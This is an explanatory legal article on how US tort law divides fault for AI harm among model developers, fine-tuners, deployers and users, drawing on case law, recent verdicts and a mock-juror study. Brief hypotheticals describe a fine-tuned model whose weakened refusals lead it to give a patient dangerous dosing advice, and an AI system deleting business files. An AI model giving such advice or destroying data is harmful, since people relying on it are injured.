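# Dividing Fault for AI Harm Among Model Developers, Fine-Tuners and Deployers

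## Who stands behind an AI system, and how does tort law split a loss?

When an AI system injures someone, more than one company has usually helped develop or deploy the system. One trained the underlying model, another may have adapted it to a particular trade, and a third used it to serve customers or patients. Tort law lets injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them for compensation. Its rules for dividing a loss among several wrongdoers developed through cases about car crashes, defective machines and sporting accidents, long before anyone had to apply them to AI. In the United States, these rules come mainly from state courts and legislatures, and they differ from state to state.

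An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, carry legal fault or pay anyone, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. The whole loss has to fall on people and companies, and that can include the victim.

### The companies and people in the chain

The chain starts with a base model, a general-purpose AI model that others adapt or build into products. The **developer** is the company that trained the base model, chose its safety training and testing, and decided what data to train it on and how to release it.

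A **fine-tuner** further trains a model that someone else trained, changing its behaviour or abilities. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) study everyone who modifies another company's model. They find that this slightly wider group is large and ranges from individuals to big corporations. These firms often know a field such as health care better than the original developer does. A fine-tuner controls the extra training data and whatever testing follows.

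The **model host**, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, stores models for others to download and can take them down. The **deployer** is the business that puts the system into use with customers, patients, employees or the public. It decides what the system is for, what warnings people see and whether a human checks the answers. The **user** types the question and acts on the reply. The **victim** is often the user but can also be someone who has never used the system, such as a person whose voice a scammer clones.

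One company can hold more than one of these positions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards is both fine-tuner and deployer.

How much a developer can do after releasing a model depends on how the developer gives others access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access options. At the closed end, people can reach the model only through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through such an interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use and fix a problem for everyone at once.

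With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the copies. If a hosting platform removes the model, casual users may give up, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and firms that built on the old one inherit its flaws. Safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully) are also much easier to remove. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release. A developer that publishes weights therefore has little control over what happens next, but it chose to give up that control, and it is not obvious which of these facts should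 count for more.

Each company also knows things the others do not. Williams and colleagues point out that a fine-tuner may not know enough about the base model to spot the risks of its own changes, while the developer cannot predict every change others will make. These gaps matter for liability because much of tort law depends on what a party could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes treating an AI system as a stack of layers, registering who holds each one, and assigning liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer where it occurred. This would work well for a failure confined to one layer, such as a corrupted database. It helps less when a base model contains dangerous knowledge, fine-tuning weakens the refusals that kept it from users, and a deployer passes the answers on unchecked. Someone then has to compare how much each of the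 three layers contributed to the failure.

### What makes a party liable

The basic claim is negligence, which *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) breaks down into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. The victim has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

*Duty* is usually easy to establish. Tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty does not come from a contract. A patient can therefore sue a developer they have never dealt with. Choi acknowledges that some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom the developer could not have foreseen at release.

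*Breach* means falling short of reasonable care. The standard is objective, so in Choi's account even an unpaid hobbyist has to know what any reasonably prudent AI modeller would know. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would not excuse a small fine-tuning firm, but the firm would not have to keep up with research that practitioners have not yet adopted.

*Factual cause* depends on whether the injury would have happened anyway. A developer might argue, for example, that no extra safety measure would have prevented it. *Proximate cause* then excludes injuries that are too remote or too hard to foresee. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger proximate cause argument when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. He gives little weight to the argument that the model was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, since a company that releases a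 volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for it.

*Injury* normally means bodily harm or property damage, plus the resulting bills and lost wages. Courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone.

Under strict products liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, without proof that the company was careless. The dispute is about what was wrong with the product rather than how the company behaved. In practice, strict liability differs less from negligence than its name suggests. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of products liability law, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of standards, some stricter than others, that varies by state.

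It is also uncertain whether an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is one, and the most common answer was that it is not unless it comes inside a physical product. One of Choi's doubts about product status concerns systems that teams of people continually manage and service. That doubt seems weaker for downloaded weights, which the developer no longer services.

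These tests can make all the companies in a chain liable for the same injury, but they do not determine how to divide the loss. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on harm involving AI agents, points out that foreseeability helps establish that a duty exists but leaves open how to allocate fault among several parties. An overdose, for example, may have been foreseeable to the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer.

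### From all or nothing to percentages

Some harms are easy to divide. If one driver breaks a cyclist's arm and another later breaks her leg, each driver pays for the injury they caused. But an overdose that destroys a patient's kidneys is an indivisible injury, meaning that nobody can separate it into parts caused by different wrongdoers. Each company's carelessness may have been necessary for the whole injury, so the loss can't be divided by causation. American courts and legislatures have mostly chosen to divide such losses by fault instead.

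Tort law took a long time to allow losses to be split by fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which lawyers usually trace to the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), any carelessness by the victim that contributed to the injury generally defeated the whole claim. The case that ended this rule in California arose from a crash in November 1968. Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street, and a taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles an hour, drove through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li recovered nothing.

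The Supreme Court of California, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), replaced the old rule with comparative negligence. Under this system, now often called by the broader name comparative fault, each responsible person, including the victim, is assigned a percentage of responsibility, and the victim's damages are reduced by the victim's own percentage. The court reasoned that when liability is based on fault, its extent should depend on the extent of the fault. By then, 25 states had already changed the rule by statute, and Florida had done so by court decision.

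The court chose the "pure" form, in which even a victim who bears most of the fault recovers something. Many states had instead barred recovery once the victim's share of the fault reached about half. The judges objected that a victim with 49% of the fault would then recover 51% of the damages, while a victim with 50% would get nothing. They were also concerned that Wisconsin's cut-off had led to numerous appeals over whether the two sides were equally at fault. Thresholds of 50% or 51% are still the usual compromise, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

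*Li* involved one injured driver and, in effect, one opponent. The Supreme Court of California deliberately left cases with several wrongdoers undecided, then took one up three years later in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978). Glen Gregos, a teenager, had crushed his spine in a cross-country motorcycle race for novices and lost the use of his legs. He sued the organisers, including the American Motorcycle Association, which wanted to bring his parents into the case because they had signed a consent form. The Association also argued that after *Li* each wrongdoer should owe only its own percentage of the damages.

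The court rejected the association's second argument, that percentages now provided a way to divide the damage. The judges answered that being able to compare two parties' fault does not make the injury itself divisible, because each careless party is still a cause of all of it. They added that many victims are entirely blameless, and that a victim who is careless about their own safety has not wronged anyone in the way a defendant has. They also noted that if each defendant owed only its own percentage, victims would lose part of their compensation whenever one of the defendants could not pay.

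Between defendants, however, the court adopted comparison by fault. Until then, a wrongdoer in California could shift the whole loss to another wrongdoer or, outside a narrow statute, none of it. The court illustrated the problem with an earlier case in which Ford had asked its dealers to recall certain 1964 Thunderbirds with faulty brake lights. A dealer and a leasing agency failed to recall one of the cars, and an accident followed. Ford settled with the injured customer for $72,000 but recovered nothing from the other two, because it was too much at fault to shift the whole loss and the law did not allow it to shift part. The case resembles an AI supply chain fairly closely, since an upstream company supplied a flawed product and a business nearer the customer failed to act on a warning. After *American Motorcycle*, a company in Ford's position could ask the others to bear part of the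 loss in proportion to their fault.

### Collecting from more than one defendant

The 1978 decision dealt with two separate relationships: the victim against the defendants, and the defendants against one another.

A state can choose *joint and several liability*, under which the victim may collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable defendant, or *several liability*, under which each defendant owes only its own percentage. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the loss is $100,000, and the victim has 1% of the fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. A owes $1,000 under several liability, but under joint and several liability the victim can demand $99,000 from A alone. Some states mix the two, for instance by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. California's Proposition 51 later made liability several rather than joint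 and several for non-economic damages such as pain and suffering.

*Contribution* lets a defendant that has paid more than its share recover the excess from others liable for the same harm. In the example, A could seek $98,000 from B. *Indemnity* shifts the whole loss from one liable party to another, either by a rule of law or under a contract. The partial indemnity that the California court created in 1978 is effectively contribution, and the judges thought the difference between the two was more formal than real.

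Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers, usually both corporations, can settle their shares of a loss by contract. This is plausible for a deployer that buys access from a developer, but less so for a firm that downloads open weights, since it may never have negotiated with the developer.

### Three separate questions

Courts treat whether a party is liable, what its percentage of fault is, and who pays as separate questions. Much confusion about AI liability comes from mixing them up. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants* (2025), a standard jury instruction, jurors first decide each defendant's liability separately. They then find the victim's total damages and, if disputed, the comparative fault of everyone involved. They must not divide the damages among the defendants, because the judge does that after the verdict.

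New Mexico follows a similar order. Its Supreme Court's model verdict form, *UJI 13 302F NMRA* (2025), has the jury first write down the total loss, without reducing it for anyone's negligence, and then a percentage for each person, adding up to 100%.

A developer bears a share of the loss only if it is liable. If it took reasonable care and sold nothing defective, it owes nothing, however large a part its model played in the accident. Victims have a similar protection. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2003), a defendant who wants the victim to bear a share must prove both that the victim was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

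A defendant with a small share of the fault can still have to pay a large share of the loss. Defendant A, with 1% of the fault, might have to pay 99% of the loss and then try to get most of it back.

### A running example

A developer releases a base model with open weights. A small firm fine-tunes it to give medical advice and unintentionally weakens its refusals, so it answers questions the base model would have declined. A clinic chain deploys the fine-tuned model to its patients. One patient follows dangerous dosing advice from the model and suffers an indivisible injury.

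The loss is $1,000,000, of which $600,000 is economic (medical bills and lost earnings) and $400,000 is non-economic (pain and suffering). Verdict forms often list the two separately, and some states apply different payment rules to each.

Suppose all three companies are liable and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 45% to the fine-tuner, 30% to the clinic chain and 5% to the patient. These shares are illustrative. If all three companies can pay, the loss is split as follows.

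| Party | Share of fault | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | Total borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Fine-tuner | 45% | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Clinic chain | 30% | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Patient | 5% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The patient recovers $950,000. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, that 5% would have reduced the recovery to zero.

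If all three companies can pay, each bears the same share of the loss under several liability as under joint and several liability. Under several liability, the patient collects each company's share separately. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $950,000 from the clinic chain, which would then claim $200,000 from the developer and $450,000 from the fine-tuner, leaving it to bear $300,000. The results differ when one of the companies, most likely the small fine-tuning firm, cannot pay.

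## How does a jury arrive at percentages of fault?

Jurors hear the evidence, receive a short list of factors to weigh, and assign percentages of fault that add up to 100, without a formula for reaching them. The most careful statement of what they should weigh is the volume on apportionment (2000) in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its restatements are not binding until a court adopts them. It drafted this volume because almost every state had adopted some form of comparative liability. Under the volume's method, the jury first divides the harm by cause where it can, then compares the parties' responsibility for the rest.

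### Separating harms by cause

If a company's conduct caused only part of the victim's losses, and the evidence gives the jury a reasonable basis for working out which part, the company is liable only for that part. The previous Restatement had much the same rule. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* explains that it called for dividing damages by cause where the harms were distinct or where a single harm could reasonably be divided.

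Suppose the clinic chain in the running example also gave the patient a contaminated injection, and the infection cost her $50,000. The developer and the fine-tuner had nothing to do with the injection, so the clinic chain alone bears that $50,000, and the jury leaves it out when dividing the $1,000,000 for the overdose.

The case is harder if the patient followed the dosing advice for two months, and the clinic's staff told her to carry on when she reported feeling ill after the first. If doctors can determine how much of the kidney damage occurred in each month, the jury treats each month's damage as a separate injury with its own set of percentages. The clinic's share would presumably be larger for the second month. If doctors can't determine this, the jury treats the damage as one indivisible injury and assigns a single set of percentages.

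Time and place can separate harms in this way, but the layers of an AI system usually can't. The patient received one wrong answer, and the base model, the fine-tuning and the clinic's decision to pass it on all contributed. Most disputes between developers, fine-tuners and deployers will therefore probably go straight to the comparison of responsibility.

### Comparing responsibility for the rest

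Section 8 of the Restatement gives the jury two factors. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The official comments add how unreasonable the conduct was and what abilities the person had. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. For this factor, the comments list how remote the connection is, when each person acted, and how closely the injury matches the risk the conduct created.

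The second factor, how directly the conduct led to the injury, is easy to confuse with factual cause, which has already been established for everyone who receives a percentage. Section 8 doesn't specify how much weight either factor carries, or what to do when one supports a larger share of fault and the other a smaller one. That would happen if a developer behaved recklessly two years before the patient was injured and two other companies stood between the developer and the patient.

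### Comparing carelessness with a defective product

The factors fit best when every party was careless. A strictly liable company may have taken every reasonable precaution and still sold a defective product, and it is not obvious what a jury should compare in that case.

The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). In October 1970, Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway at 50 to 70 miles an hour. The car spun, the driver's door flew open, and Daly fell out and died of head injuries. He would probably have had only minor injuries if he had stayed inside. His family sued General Motors and the car's distributors, relying only on strict liability. Their expert said that the fence had pressed an exposed button on the door handle, which opened the latch. The defendants told the jury that Daly had been drunk and had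 used neither the seat belt nor the door lock, and the jury found in their favor.

The court ordered a new trial because the jurors might have treated Daly's own conduct as a complete defence. It also held that in future cases a victim's carelessness would reduce the damages in a strict liability claim, as it does in a negligence claim.

Opponents of this rule said that it compared unlike things. The majority partly agreed, writing that when a user sues only the manufacturer, nobody is really comparing fault with fault, and that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" would be a better description. The judges kept the name comparative fault because everyone already used it. Their main argument was that the rule would not defeat the purpose of the manufacturer's liability, because victims would still not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer would still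 pay for everything except the victim's own share. They also doubted that manufacturers would become less careful, since no manufacturer can count on its victims being careless.

The majority was confident that juries could make the comparison, because they had long made a similar one in claims by seamen injured on unseaworthy ships. Justice Jefferson, dissenting on this point, compared it to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and calling the total 100%. The maritime cases don't fully resolve his objection, because they show that juries will produce a number when a court asks for one, but not that a second jury would produce a similar number.

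Two months later, the same court, the Supreme Court of California, applied the idea to two defendants in *Safeway Stores, Inc. v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a case much closer to an AI supply chain. A woman needed surgery after a Safeway shopping cart broke and fell on her foot, and the jury awarded her $25,000. It put 80% of the fault on Safeway, which had failed to maintain the cart, and 20% on Nest-Kart, the manufacturer, which was liable only because the cart was defective. The trial judge thought that California's contribution statute required an equal split, though he admitted that the jury's split was more sensible. The Supreme Court held that the jury's percentages could stand. Otherwise, it reasoned, a careless manufacturer could pass most of the loss to a more careless store, but a careful one could not.

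The clinic chain resembles Safeway because it put someone else's product in front of the public without checking it. The developer resembles Nest-Kart. There was also a company in between, Technibilt, which had sometimes repaired Safeway's carts, and the jury cleared it. The comparison is imperfect because Nest-Kart sold a finished cart that nobody had rebuilt to do something new. But *Safeway* establishes that a California court can divide fault between a strictly liable supplier and a careless operator.

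### What would move the developer's share

The developer's 20% share in the running example would suit a company that knew generally that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, mentioned the risk briefly in its documentation and ran no tests of its own.

Now suppose that the developer had measured the effect, warned medical firms about it, and released a free test for them to run after fine-tuning. Its only lapse was publishing the warning a few weeks late, though still before the fine-tuner began work. The fine-tuner ignored both the warning and the test, and the wrong dose came from a mislabelled table in its own training data. The developer contributed to the harm only by not making the model's refusals sturdy enough to stop the answer. A jury could reasonably assign the developer 5% of the fault. If the jury decided that the late warning was still reasonable care, and found no defect in the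 model, the developer's share would be zero.

Suppose instead that the developer's tests before release showed that a few hours of harmless medical fine-tuning removed the refusals, and that the model then recommended overdoses. The developer set the results aside and told health companies that the refusals would survive fine-tuning. The base model already contained the wrong dose, and the fine-tuner ran the usual tests without finding it. Because the developer knew about the risk that injured the patient, assigning it 40% of the fault seems plausible.

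The table gives each party's part of the $1,000,000 loss if all three companies can pay. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Party | Original example | Developer warned and tested | Developer hid its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% ($200,000) | 5% ($50,000) | 40% ($400,000) |
| Fine-tuner | 45% ($450,000) | 55% ($550,000) | 30% ($300,000) |
| Clinic chain | 30% ($300,000) | 35% ($350,000) | 25% ($250,000) |
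| Patient | 5% ($50,000) | 5% ($50,000) | 5% ($50,000) |

The clinic chain does the same thing in all three columns, yet what it owes ranges from $250,000 to $350,000. Each company's share depends on how its fault compares with the others', so each has a reason to gather evidence about the others. Much of that evidence, such as the developer's internal test results and the fine-tuner's training data, is held by the company it would hurt.

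### A driver and a carmaker: *Benavides v. Tesla*

Real verdicts that divide fault between an automated system's maker and someone else are rare. The best known concerns a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. This account of the crash comes from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

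In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that compensatory damages were $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla owed 33% of that, about $43 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages (money meant to punish rather than compensate) on Tesla alone, which brought the amount it owed to about $243 million. Some early coverage, including O'Kane's *Tesla partly liable in Florida Autopilot trial, jury awards $329M in damages* (2025), gave a figure of $329 million, which also includes McGee's share of the compensatory damages.

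The verdict is not final. The trial judge refused to set it aside in February 2026, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, IT之家, and Tesla appealed. 快科技 reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would help Tesla only if the court tripled Tesla's own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which gives about $128 million, because three times the full $129 million is far more than the jury awarded. If the attorneys general are right, Tesla's percentage of fault would affect its punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation.

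The two sides disputed both of the Restatement's factors. On awareness of risk, the plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted by DW, said that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere, while Elon Musk was telling the world that it drove better than people. On who was closest to the harm, Tesla answered that the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day (Michigan Public, 2025). Juries don't explain their percentages, so nobody can say which evidence produced the 33%.

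The jury did not assign all of the fault to a distracted driver who admitted responsibility. This matters for layered AI because it suggests that a company that knows where its system is unsafe, and can restrict its use there, may bear a substantial share of fault even when a human was supposed to be watching. A developer has similar control over a model it runs on its own computers, but little over one whose weights it has published.

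The case is much less useful for dividing fault between companies. Tesla designed the software, built the car and sold the two together, so it was both developer and deployer. The verdict doesn't show how the jury would have divided the 33% between Tesla and another firm if Tesla had bought its driving model from that firm.

### Two companies side by side: Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury divided fault between Meta and YouTube in March 2026. The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers, was a 20-year-old woman who said using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The jury found both companies negligent after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026).

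The *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, from the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, lists the questions the jurors answered before they reached any percentages. Meta had a separate form. The jurors first decided that YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They then found that the company knew or should have known of a danger to minors that users would not recognise, and that it had failed to give a warning that a reasonable platform would have given.

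The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It divided $3 million in punitive damages the same way, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, as Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports. Each claim needed the agreement of only nine of the 12 jurors, and two jurors consistently disagreed with the rest about liability.

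This verdict is not final either. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) describes challenges by both companies.

The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility divided between Meta and YouTube, not its share of everything that harmed K.G.M. The separate *Verdict Form* on compensation listed only those two companies and required their shares to add up to 100%. Jurors could not use it to assign any responsibility to K.G.M., her family, or TikTok and Snap, which had also been defendants but settled before the trial. In Miami, by contrast, the jury could assign 67% to McGee even though, as O'Kane notes, the plaintiffs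 had sued him separately.

The choice of names on the form can matter as much as the evidence. If the form in the running example left out the fine-tuner, and the jury kept the other three parties in the same proportions, the developer's share would rise from 20% to about 36%, the clinic chain's from 30% to about 55% and the patient's from 5% to about 9%, even though nobody's conduct had changed.

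The Los Angeles case also differed from an AI supply chain. Meta and YouTube ran separate platforms, and K.G.M. used both. Neither company built its product on the other's, so the jury did not have to decide whether one should have caught the other's mistake, which is the central question between a developer and a clinic. The verdict does show that jurors will compare the design decisions of two digital services and give them clearly unequal shares.

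More verdicts would help, but companies often settle before a jury can compare their fault, and a confidential settlement leaves no percentages to study. In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Tesla has settled other Autopilot cases since the Miami verdict, including one over a car that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, IT之家 reports.

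### An experiment with mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues took a more controlled approach in November 2026. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and trained them in a simplified version of legal fault. Each participant then judged two of four short scenarios:

- a scam in which a cloned voice convinced a man that there had been a kidnapping
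- a weight-loss plan that someone got from an AI system and gave to a friend with kidney problems
- an author's manuscript that leaked after an editor put it into an AI system
- an AI system that deleted business files from a shared server that had no backups

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. In the second, they learned that the AI system can't legally carry fault and divided the 100% again among the other three. In the third, they learned some of the legal rules that turn percentages into money, then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or recover.

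About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one scenario. They did so more often when the deployer had a causal role, in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted files, compared with 16% for the kidnapping scam and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Participants who thought of their everyday AI systems as having minds were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

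When the AI system was no longer an option, participants had to assign its share to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of where that share went, and three participants who judged the manuscript scenario illustrate how the measures differ. All three first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

| Allocation | Victim | Deployer | User |
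|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1: deployer takes the AI's whole 15% | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Benchmark 2: all three scaled up in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The absolute measure uses the first benchmark, under which the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Any fault that goes to the victim or user instead is "leakage". Leakage was zero for the first participant, 8 percentage points for the second (2 to the victim and 6 to the user), and 25 points for the third.

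The proportional measure uses the second benchmark, which removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share until the total is 100% again. The second participant did this, apart from rounding, and so leaked nothing on this measure. The third participant still leaked about 17 points, 13 of them to the victim. On a loss of $1,000,000, raising the victim's share from 10% to 25% would cost the victim another $150,000 under pure comparative fault.

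Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 judgments. By the absolute measure, part of its share leaked in 71 of them, or 73%: to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (Scaling up is impossible when the AI had all the fault, so two judgments dropped out.)

The 27% is the more informative figure. The 73% includes people who merely kept everyone else's relative shares the same, and they count as leaking only on the prior view that the deployer ought to pay. Even the 27% may slightly overstate the effect of removing the AI, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, and some participants may simply have changed their minds. Still, about a quarter of these judgments moved more fault to a victim or user than keeping relative shares the same would have done.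 California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a juror could still think it did and then look for someone else to blame.

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings once they know the financial consequences. If a victim who is 50% at fault can recover nothing, for instance, a sympathetic juror might choose 49%. One participant did this and kept the same explanation. Another raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole recoverable loss, after assuming a fact that was not in the scenario. None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained themselves mentioned the money.

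Such changes were rare. Across the four threshold rules, learning the rule increased the share of judgments on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable one. For the rule that makes a deployer with at least 51% of the fault liable for all the damages, the interval ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 14.9. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of real cases by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where this would bar recovery. That study could not establish that the rule caused the difference, but it is a reason not to dismiss the possibility. Nguyen and colleagues use the small effect in their own experiment as part of their argument for making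 careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable.

Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. In the second phase, their answers predicted which party would get more fault much better than they predicted the amounts. The party with more of these features received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when a participant gave two parties identical answers, the two shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the shares had been shuffled at random. A lawyer for the developer in the running example might therefore predict with some confidence that the fine-tuner will get the larger share, but have little idea whether the developer's share will be 10% or 30%.

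The participants each read a paragraph online, with no lawyers, witnesses or deliberation, while the Los Angeles jurors deliberated for nine days. The main limitation for dividing fault along an AI supply chain, though, is that no scenario had a developer separate from the deployer. Some participants called the deployer the "developer" in their comments, which suggests that they saw a single company behind the system.

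The absolute measure assumes that the AI's share of fault belongs to the deployer, which is reasonable when one company both trained the system and runs it. But if a clinic runs a model that two other firms trained, a juror could trace the AI's behaviour to any of the three. Jurors might then shift blame to the developer, or they might blame the clinic because it is the company the patient dealt with. The closest evidence that Nguyen and colleagues cite is a study by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more. That study compared developers with users and did not cover a deployer like the clinic.

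## When does a base-model developer answer as a component supplier?

A developer whose model is built into another company's product resembles a **component supplier**, a company that makes a part of someone else's finished product. Courts usually don't hold component suppliers liable for defects in the finished product, so the developer may escape liability altogether by arguing that the other company turned a safe part into a dangerous product. Tesla could not make this argument because it was both developer and deployer.

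The standard statement of the rule is section 5 of the American Law Institute's volume on products liability (1997), a companion to its volume on apportionment. Under section 5, a company that sells or otherwise distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

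A component can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A supplier that fails to disclose a hidden danger can therefore be liable even if the component works as designed. European law also has a rule for defective components.

An accident at a microwave oven factory in Memphis illustrates the protection suppliers get. Sharp, which ran the factory, used six Komatsu metal presses on one production line. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke its infrared beam. But the layout put a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996 McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old labourer, reached into the press to clear a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. His own expert criticised the line rather than the press.

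A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee whether state law included the component parts doctrine. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp.* (2001), the Tennessee court answered that it did and adopted section 5. It found that every court that had considered the doctrine had accepted it.

The rule exists mainly because suppliers often know little about the products their components go into. If Komatsu had to answer for Sharp's production line, it would need experts to review the layout of every factory that used its presses, which is already the factory owners' job. A base-model developer could make the same argument more strongly, since one model may go into both a medical chatbot and a tax program.

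The argument is weaker when the supplier helped design the finished product. According to the official comments on section 5, a supplier may participate substantially by designing a component specifically for the product, helping to redesign the product to fit the component, or playing a large role in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is giving technical advice on its own.

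New Mexico's wording is different. Its jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, covers a component that causes injury if it is substantially unchanged in the finished product, or is in a condition in which one could reasonably have expected it to be used. A substantial change relieves the supplier only if the change helped cause the harm. Under that test, fine-tuning would matter more than whether the developer took part in the design.

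### When the danger is in what the supplier sold

Suppliers of raw materials have the most protection. The comments on section 5 state that sand, gravel or kerosene cannot be defectively designed, and that a manufacturer that puts such a material to a bad use is responsible for that decision. Suppliers may still be liable for contamination. Fischer (2002) gives the example of raw coffee beans containing arsenic, whose supplier would be liable under the previous Restatement, but adds that courts seldom hold raw-material suppliers liable.

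California courts call their version of this rule the bulk-supplier doctrine. In a 1998 case about silicone breast implants, an appeals court held that the silicone supplier had no duty to warn patients, even though it knew how the implant maker was using its silicone. The court set four conditions for applying the doctrine: the material must not be inherently dangerous, the buyer must be sophisticated and buy in bulk, manufacturing must substantially change the material, and the supplier must have only a limited role in making the finished product.

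Asbestos fails the first condition. In the 1970s a broker called Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Traces ended up in Johns-Manville's cement pipe. William Webb handled the pipe, which carried no warning, as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such a knowledgeable buyer, and the trial judge overturned the verdict against it.

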